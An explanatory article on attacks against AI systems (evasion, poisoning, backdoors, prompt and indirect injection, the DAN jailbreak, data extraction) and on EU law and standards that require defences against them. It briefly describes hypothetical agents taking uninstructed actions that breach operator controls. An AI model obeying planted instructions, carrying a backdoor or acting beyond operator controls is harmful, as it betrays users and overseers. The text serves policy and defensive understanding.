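# Regulatory responses to security threats against AI systems

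## What attacks on AI systems are

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate, unauthorized attempt to change what the system does, extract information it holds, or steal the system itself. Governments have begun to respond with laws, technical standards and official guidance. Evaluating these responses requires some knowledge of what an attacker can do to an AI system, and of why there is often no specific flaw to patch, as there usually is in insecure software.

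Developers build most current AI systems by machine learning rather than by writing out rules. They start with a mathematical function that has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and run a program that compares the function's outputs with examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process is called training, and it produces a model. Inference is using the finished model to compute an output from a new input, such as a photograph or a question. Spam filters work this way, as do the large language models behind chatbots, which compute a likely continuation of the text they receive. Training often has two stages, a long one on huge quantities of internet data and a shorter one, called fine-tuning, that adapts the model to a task or trains it to refuse harmful requests. Many companies only fine-tune a model that somebody else built.

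Much of the vocabulary for attacks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current final edition of its taxonomy, known as AI 100-2. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong outputs, or get at restricted information. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds the goal of getting round the owner's restrictions on outputs. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning full knowledge of the system, including its weights, to "black-box", meaning they can only send inputs and see the results. A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about these factors, and a claim that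 a system is secure means little without one.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the model's input, after training has ended. The altered input, called an adversarial example, causes a mistake the attacker wants and often looks unremarkable to a person. Given an image classifier *f* and a photograph *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label the attacker has chosen. This calculation is fairly routine for someone who has the model's weights, because the calculus developers use to reduce the model's error by adjusting its weights can also be used to increase that error by adjusting the pixels.

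An attacker without the model's weights can send the system many slightly different inputs and estimate from its answers how to change an input to fool it. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute model, craft an adversarial example on it, and use that example against the target, because examples made for one model often fool others. Researchers have fooled systems with physical objects, including black and white stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition.

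Documented attackers have used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US state workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. Researchers studying a commercial phishing-page detector examined 4,600 samples that it had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A security requirement aimed only at tiny, mathematically chosen changes would miss most of these attacks.

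### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and the developer unknowingly trains the fault into the model. The simplest method is to mislabel examples, but attackers often can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software assigns the label. Subtler methods therefore alter the example and leave its label unchanged. Some poisoning degrades the whole model, which developers can usually see in their accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs and barely affects overall accuracy, so it is much harder to defend against.

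The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Both systems kept learning after release, so outsiders could influence what they learned. A model trained once on web data can be attacked through its dataset. Publishers of training datasets may distribute a list of links instead of the content, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new material there. The poisoned portion can be a small share of the dataset.

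A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017, researchers demonstrated BadNets, the first recorded backdoor attack. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class they had picked. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off its refusals. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to use the trigger by chance.

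In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model and publishes it for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more widely, to include corrupt contributions to a model that several parties train together, but for generative AI the supply chain is the main concern. Researchers have found that backdoors in pre-trained models can survive both a user's own fine-tuning and further safety training. Others have exploited quantization, which is commonly used to round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They produced a language model that appeared benign at full precision and became harmful once rounded, so a customer who tested only the full-precision version would miss the harmful behavior. These findings come from laboratory research, and the real-world poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve poisoned data.

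### Prompt injection

A language model in an application receives its input as one continuous text. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the application developer's instructions, such as to act as a concise financial assistant. The user's words follow. In direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. The user may want the model to disclose the system prompt or to produce output it was trained to refuse. The second kind of attack is called a jailbreak.

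Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations of why manual jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a request for role-play can make these objectives conflict. The second is that safety training may not cover every kind of text the model can process. If the training consisted mostly of plain text in common languages, the model may refuse a request in English but comply when the same request is written in a rare language or a simple code.

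ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, describes a widely reported case in guidance it wrote with agencies from ten other countries. ChatGPT users found ways to make it take on a persona called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which was supposedly free of the usual restrictions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried to stop this, but several times users got past the fix with a new version of the prompt.

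In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the application places instructions in a document, email or web page that the system later processes for someone else. The victim is often the user. In one demonstration, researchers planted instructions that made a chatbot persuade its user to reveal a name and then pass the name to the attacker through a web address. The same technique could make an email assistant forward private messages, or send the malicious email to everyone in the contact list, like a computer worm. The indirect injections in the 2025 edition of the taxonomy are researchers' demonstrations rather than recorded crimes.

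Attacks can do more harm when the target is an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a model, acts on its output through tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model. An injected instruction can make an agent take an action, such as running the attacker's code, whereas it can only make a model without tools give a bad answer. Hamin et al. (2026) have drafted a successor to AI 100-2 under the same title. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, with a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are due by 18 December 2026, and the 2025 edition remains the final text until NIST completes the new one.

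### Confidentiality attacks

In the last class of attack, the attacker sends queries and studies the outputs, without altering the system, to work out something the owner meant to keep private: the training data, the hidden instructions or the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks under "privacy", although they note that "confidentiality" is the more common term in cybersecurity.

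The clearest example is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. A model generally fits the examples it was trained on better than new ones. An attacker who can measure the model's error on a record *x*, written ℓ(*x*), therefore guesses that *x* was in the training data if ℓ(*x*) < *τ*, where the threshold *τ* is the average error on training examples. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

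Language models can also reveal training data word for word. According to ASD's ACSC, researchers reported in November 2023 that ChatGPT output memorised training text at a much higher rate than normal when asked to repeat a word forever. Some of that text contained personal information. System prompts, the hidden instructions given to a model, can leak too. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of them.

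Attackers can also steal a model by sending it enough queries to train an approximate replica. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an insurer whose competitor queries its quotation model until it can build a copy, and so benefits from the insurer's investment without sharing the cost. The replica can be commercially useful even if its weights differ from the original's. An attacker who breaks into a server and copies the weights file gets the original model, but the break-in is conventional hacking, which the NIST taxonomy leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

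### Why these are not ordinary software flaws

AI systems are software, so they can have ordinary software vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in a third-party library. Once someone finds the faulty code, a programmer corrects it and the vendor ships a patch, which removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. An adversarial example exploits a weakness the model learned, which is spread across its weights rather than located in a faulty line of code. Engineers generally cannot find mistakes by reading weights as they can by reading source code.

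Developers can make a model more resistant through adversarial training, in which they repeatedly generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data with the correct labels. This is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Developers can also place a filter around the model, but the filter is often another model, which can itself be attacked and may fail on the same inputs. Many published defences looked strong until they faced adaptive attacks, which are designed after studying the defence. One research team used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences.

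A new attack can therefore make a security test's result obsolete even if nobody has changed the model. NIST (2026) drew a similar conclusion in June, when it announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

Prompt injection also works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. But a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved web page together as text, and only its training inclines it to treat one part as an order and another as material to summarise. Developers can mark off untrusted text or train the model to give some sources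 priority over others. These measures help, but none stops every technique, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible and restrict what the model can access.

### Attacked systems and systems acting uninstructed

If an agent copies a confidential customer file to an outside address because a web page it visited contained a planted instruction to do so, that is an attack on an AI system. The damage could be identical if the agent copied the file while finishing some other task, without anyone telling it to, but that would not be an attack.

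Three US agencies drew this line in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary document published in October 2026. They were NIST, through its AI centre, CAISSI; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it.

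Under this definition, an agent hijacked by prompt injection or containing a deliberately planted backdoor counts as instructed because an adversary directed it, so the agencies do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to.

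The definition is clear on paper but may be harder to apply, because it depends on whether an instruction existed. An investigator may find no trace of one if the attacker has already taken down the web page. Using AI as a tool against other people is a separate matter, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also separates attacks on AI systems from harms due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Jailbreaks can involve both attack and misuse, since the user attacks the model's restrictions, often to misuse the capabilities they block.

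### The kinds of legal instrument

Official responses to these attacks differ in legal force. A statute is a law made by a legislature, and courts or regulators can enforce it against the people it covers. A standard is a technical specification agreed through a standards body, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Guidance is official advice, such as the NIST taxonomy, which Vassilev and colleagues state creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. Sometimes the maker may carry it out alone, and in other cases an independent body must be involved. A statute may combine these instruments by requiring an appropriate level of security, leaving the technical detail to a standard, and requiring a conformity assessment before the product goes on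 sale.

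## What the EU AI Act requires against attacks

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a statute, technical standards and conformity assessment. Its main rule on attacks is Article 15(5), which covers only high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a use on the Act's list, such as hiring, or if it is one of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or a safety component of one. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system professionally is a deployer.

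When software uses a language model to rank job applications, an applicant could add white text to a CV, invisible to a recruiter, with an instruction for the model to rank that applicant first. This is indirect prompt injection, and the example helps clarify what the software's provider would have to do under the Act.

### The wording of Article 15(5)

The first of the paragraph's three sentences, all quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to interfere with its use, outputs or performance through system vulnerabilities. The Act does not define these third parties. The employer allowed access by inviting applicants to send CVs, so "unauthorised" can only sensibly describe what this applicant does to the ranking. A recruiter who types a jailbreak is harder to classify, because the recruiter works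 for the deployer and has a login. The provider has to decide such questions first, but a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, may disagree, and a court would make the final decision. To defend its reading, the provider would need a threat model that lists who can reach the system's inputs, training data and components, and what each of them is allowed to do.

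The second sentence requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Article 8 adds that providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but neither provision sets a number to meet. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists the strength of cybersecurity protections among the checks that need judgement in context. Legal scholars are still proposing ways to make that judgement. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, offers tests for what counts as appropriate mitigation. A provider should at least be able to show what a manipulated ranking could do to applicants, which defences it considered and why it did not add more.

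For most listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial marked-up text, shows the procedures after the latest changes. Under Article 43, the provider of hiring software carries out an internal check with no outside body. The provider of a biometric system needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Regulated products follow the procedure in their sector's law. Following a harmonised standard would give any of these providers a presumption of conformity, but the cybersecurity standard is still a draft.

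The third sentence names five threats: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The first four match classes of attack in NIST's taxonomy, but the fifth is not an attack, and the Act does not explain it. Extracting training data does not change the system's use, outputs or performance, so a confidentiality attack falls under the third sentence but not obviously under the first. The Act also describes model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components "used in training", which fits poorly when a provider downloads a finished model and runs it without training it further.

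Prompt injection is missing from the list. The hidden line in the CV is arguably an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is how the Act describes an adversarial example. Putting the wrong applicant first seems to be a mistake in software meant to rank applicants on merit, even if the provider objects that the model was following instructions, as developers train it to do. The list also follows the word "include", so it need not be complete, and the general duty in the first sentence still applies. A careful provider would therefore test for injection and keep the results.

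Measures against these threats must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The Act defines none of these verbs. For the ranking software, the provider could strip invisible text from CVs before the model reads them, flag passages addressed to the model, and send flagged CVs to a person. It could also correct any affected rankings, and limit the damage from attacks it misses by never letting the software reject anyone on its own. "Resolve" is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the provider can show that one form of hidden instruction no longer works, but not that every other wording will fail. To show that it detected and responded to attacks, the provider would rely partly on automatic logs, which Article 19 requires it to keep for at least six months if it controls them.

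The words "where appropriate" qualify the whole list. A provider that trains a model from scratch on its own closed archive could reasonably leave out measures against poisoned pre-trained components. But a provider might also use the words to justify leaving out a defence that is merely expensive. The main safeguard against this is the duty to document compliance. Before sale, the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and it must keep this for ten years and prove conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. A provider that skipped a defence without recording why would struggle to do so. Its instructions for deployers must also state the tested level of cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

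### Robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, though the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The article's layout still gives a workable distinction between robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate attempts to make the system fail. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) similarly distinguishes safety, which deals with accidents and design flaws, from security, which deals with adversaries.

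Machine-learning researchers often call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the Act puts it under cybersecurity. Under the Act, a smudge on a scanned CV that confuses the ranking software is a robustness problem if it is accidental and a cybersecurity problem if an applicant designed it to confuse the software, even though the weakness in the model may be identical.

Whether a problem is classified under robustness or cybersecurity matters because the duties differ. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which sounds stricter than the "appropriate" solutions required against attackers. Paragraph 4 suggests backups as a way to achieve robustness. These help when a server fails, but a second copy of the same model is exposed to the same hidden instruction. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the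 Act does not mention cybersecurity there. A provider can meet the cybersecurity requirement through another law, but the robustness requirement still applies.

### Risk management

Article 9 requires providers to work out which risks their defences must match, through a process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates them, adds what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and adopts measures in response. Only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights count. Poisoned data that makes the software reject women would qualify, but a competitor's copy of the model might not, even if it ruined the provider.

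The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems. This probably covers the recruiter who uses the jailbreak, whether or not a recruiter is a "third party" under Article 15(5).

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider must reduce these as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. For instance, the provider of the ranking software might plant hidden instructions in 1,000 sample CVs and allow no more than five to change the order. This test would measure resistance only to those instructions, and an adaptive attacker would write new ones.

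### When meeting one law counts as meeting another

Article 42(2) gives providers one of two easier ways to show that they meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to comply if the EU has cited the scheme in its Official Journal, but only as far as the certificate covers that requirement.

The second shortcut comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products. Article 12 of that law, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1*, treats a system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements under two conditions. The product and the manufacturer's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, its formal statement that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article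 15 of the AI Act requires.

The condition about the declaration matters most, because a product could have encrypted connections and regular updates even if nobody had examined its training data. The AI Act's *Recital 77*, on the European Commission's site, addresses this gap by stating that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties of their own, so the condition's effect depends heavily on how closely authorities read the declaration.

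In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). Its recitals describe the addition as making the existing link more visible without changing how the two laws interact. Meeting Article 15 does not, in turn, exempt a product from the Cyber Resilience Act. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out that products must also still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. A product covered by both laws generally follows the AI Act's conformity procedure, so the provider avoids a duplicate assessment.

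### Dates

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, but the standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 8, 9 and 15. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act becomes available on 11 December 2027, so providers of listed systems could not use it for the first nine days.

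The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's 16 June vote on the amending regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. The official title gives the date 8 July, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as the date of signature. The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

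Under Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Ranking software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years if its design did not change significantly, even as attackers found new ways to manipulate it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

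The amendment also narrows the article's direct application to regulated products. It moves machinery to a group of products that sector law governs for most purposes, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where sector law gives equivalent or higher protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects.

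### Fines and enforcement

A provider that breaches Article 15 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

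Member states write the detailed penalty rules. When authorities set a fine, they must consider the harm done, whether the breach of the Act was intentional or negligent, and the company's technical and organisational measures. A successful attack would not by itself prove a breach of the Act, since the Act requires companies to take appropriate measures.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive responsibility for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group. This category excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems in policing, finance and justice. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A small firm that builds ranking software on another company's model will normally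 answer to a national authority, but the model's developer would answer to the AI Office for a similar product. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and impose repeated penalty payments on a company that does not cooperate.

### Whether the duties fit agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits systems with a clear boundary at launch, stable risks and a clear division of responsibility. These assumptions become less reliable, it argues, once an agent acts and adapts on its own. It considers accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of an agent's performance, though robustness is the best of the three. It also finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse.

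In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked the agent into steep discounts. A later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Article 15(5) fits this sort of manipulation poorly, because the employees were the intended customers and asking for a discount is hardly unauthorised. Its list of threats is no more helpful, because it centres on training data, pre-trained components and inputs that cause mistakes, and does not mention tools or the permissions an agent holds.

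The best reply is that the list only gives examples. The general duty covers any unauthorised party who alters a system's use or outputs, and foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components that give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Only suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. A good standard could add prompt injection and tool permissions without any change to the Act.

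Article 15 would not apply to an AI agent that runs a vending machine, because that is not a listed high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents in general are not necessarily high-risk. The Commission can add new uses under Article 7, and autonomy is one factor it considers, but it can only add them within areas already on the list. An office agent with access to a company's email and payments could remain outside Article 15 unless someone intends it for a listed purpose. The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models may apply to the underlying model, but they do not put the agent's own provider under Article 15.

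### Whether language models can comply at all

Ludvigsen concludes that companies' use of language models to build and run security infrastructure often conflicts with good security practice and EU legal obligations, because the models have inherent weaknesses. Ludvigsen argues that symbolic AI, which follows rules that programmers write and so behaves predictably, would avoid most of these weaknesses, though it too has problems with traceability. Part of the argument is dated because it relies on studies from 2022 and 2023 that found the coding assistant Copilot weak at anything beyond basic programming, and models have improved greatly since then. The concern that outsiders can manipulate the models still holds, and it also applies to Article 15(5). If no known technique stops every prompt injection, it is unclear how a provider can declare a system built on a language model resilient.

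The duty probably applies to the whole system, of which the model is only one part. A model that sometimes obeys hidden text may be acceptable in software that sorts CVs for a recruiter who reads them all, but may be unacceptable in software that rejects applicants automatically. Article 9 allows some remaining risk, and Ludvigsen's own remedies include adding secondary systems around the model and not using such models in certain situations. On this reading, providers can use a language model in their system and still comply, but some designs should never go on sale. For most listed uses, though, the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and without a finished standard, an authority that disagrees has little to judge that decision against.

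## How the EU requirement becomes a technical standard

CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies that write Europe's standards, will supply the technical detail behind Article 15(5). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has produced a draft standard, prEN 18282. Companies that follow the final version should gain a legal presumption that they meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement. As of December 2026, three and a half years after the Commission requested the standard, companies cannot yet rely on it.

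### From request to draft

In May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that they missed this deadline. They had already reported significant delays in September 2024, and work on the cybersecurity standard began only on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN.

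The European Commission then issued a new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which reflected the final text of the Act and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, they explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. The Act's wording probably added to the work, because it doesn't define a "model flaw" or what it means to "resolve" an attack, and the drafters had to decide both.

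The Commission will still judge the finished standard against the 2025 request. The cybersecurity standard must cover every element of Article 15(5) and take account of the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. Like the other nine standards, it must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. It must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as good practice accepted in the field and not necessarily the latest experimental research. A newly published defence would therefore not normally be included.

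In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it won approval at the enquiry stage, when national bodies vote and comment on it. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported that the boards had also put off new AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

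When the formal vote is skipped, the committee addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. For example, if a national body voted yes but commented that the text had too little on prompt injection, CEN and CENELEC would publish the text unchanged, and providers would work from it until a new edition appeared.

The cybersecurity draft went out to the national bodies on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the date in the standards catalogue. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026) lists a twelve-week ballot from that day. National bodies ran shorter public comment periods within it, and Germany's lasted from 15 May to 15 July. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, costs at least €149.80, and the free sample contains only the contents list, introduction, scope and some of the definitions. In 2024 the EU's Court of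 Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and people may ask the Commission for copies, so access should improve later. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about the drafting process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

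### From draft to presumption

By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards the Commission requested, EN 18286 on quality management. The cybersecurity standard, a draft titled *Artificial intelligence*, was still in development. Its catalogue entry lists a projected publication date of 12 January 2027.

EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. It did go through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June, as the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The process took just under a year from the start of the enquiry to citation.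 At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would reach the Official Journal in late April 2027, about seven months before the high-risk rules start for listed uses.

It could easily take longer. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, while defences against attacks on AI are new and experts disagree more about them. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the projected publication date, though the Commission has extended it once and could do so again.

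Publication alone gives a standard no legal effect under the Act. Even a standard written at the Commission's request creates no presumption of conformity by itself, which many practitioners miss, according to Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. The presumption begins when the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Before that, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law. It hires consultants to do this for some laws but decided to assess standards for the AI Act itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. Commission officials also attend the committee's meetings, so they can raise objections early, but they do not draft the standard.

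The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. Suppose a market surveillance authority questions the defences in a piece of hiring software. Without a cited standard, the provider has to persuade the authority that its defences were "appropriate". If there is a cited standard and the provider can show that it followed it, the authority has to show that the software still falls short of Article 15(5).

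Providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply only with the requirements it covers. An annex, Annex ZA in the draft, must list those requirements clause by clause. A provider that followed only the cybersecurity standard would not be presumed to meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness or human oversight.

If the standard does not arrive in time, the Commission can fall back on common specifications, which it writes itself. In October 2026 it proposed to clarify when it may use them, set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and let interim results of standards work support conformity. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The cybersecurity standard will have taken about four years from request to citation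 if it keeps pace with EN 18286.

### What the draft contains

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is about 55 pages long. Its requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, roughly in the order a provider would carry them out. Clause 5 sets out a general framework. Clause 6 covers circumstances, meaning the system's operational context, its deployment conditions and the assets that need protection. Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the system, and clause 8 covers the threats that could exploit them. Clause 9 requires the provider to determine which of the resulting risks are relevant, and also covers risk acceptance. Clause 10 covers measures, clause 11 testing and clause 12 documentation.

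Clause 10 is the longest. It takes the five threats that Article 15(5) names and the five verbs that describe what measures must do, and gives each combination its own subclause:

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 |
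| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 |
| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 |

The grid makes it hard for a provider to overlook a whole category of defence. For example, a company that focused only on screening its training data would have to consider what to do once poisoned data got through.

The definitions fill several gaps in the Act. To detect is to identify an attack or attempted attack, and a control limits or contains the consequences over time. A model flaw is an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. Configuration includes system prompts, so a carelessly written system prompt could be a model flaw. The definition of model poisoning is broad enough to include tampering with a model's parameters, which helps with a question the Act leaves open about providers that download a finished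 model and run it without further training.

Generative AI has no row in the grid. A separate subclause, 10.6, covers its threats, without subheadings for the five kinds of response. In the German edition, 10.6 and clause 11 start on the same page, so 10.6 takes up less than a page, while confidentiality attacks get more than two. A provider building on a language model will probably look in 10.6 first and will find much less detail than a provider of an image classifier finds under adversarial attacks. The subclause could still be strict despite its length, and it may rely on measures elsewhere in clause 10.

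The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the standard. Under Principle 1, the standard applies mainly to high-risk systems, though it can also be used for others. Under Principle 2, it complements conventional cybersecurity, which is outside its scope, so a provider could follow the standard fully and still leave its servers open to conventional attacks.

Principle 3 matters more in practice. Because defences are not equally mature or available for every type of system, it allows a provider to use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. A small company that rents a language model from a large developer usually cannot retrain it to resist attacks, but it can filter what the model reads and restrict what its output can do. A standard that required retraining would shut such companies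 out or push them to retrain badly.

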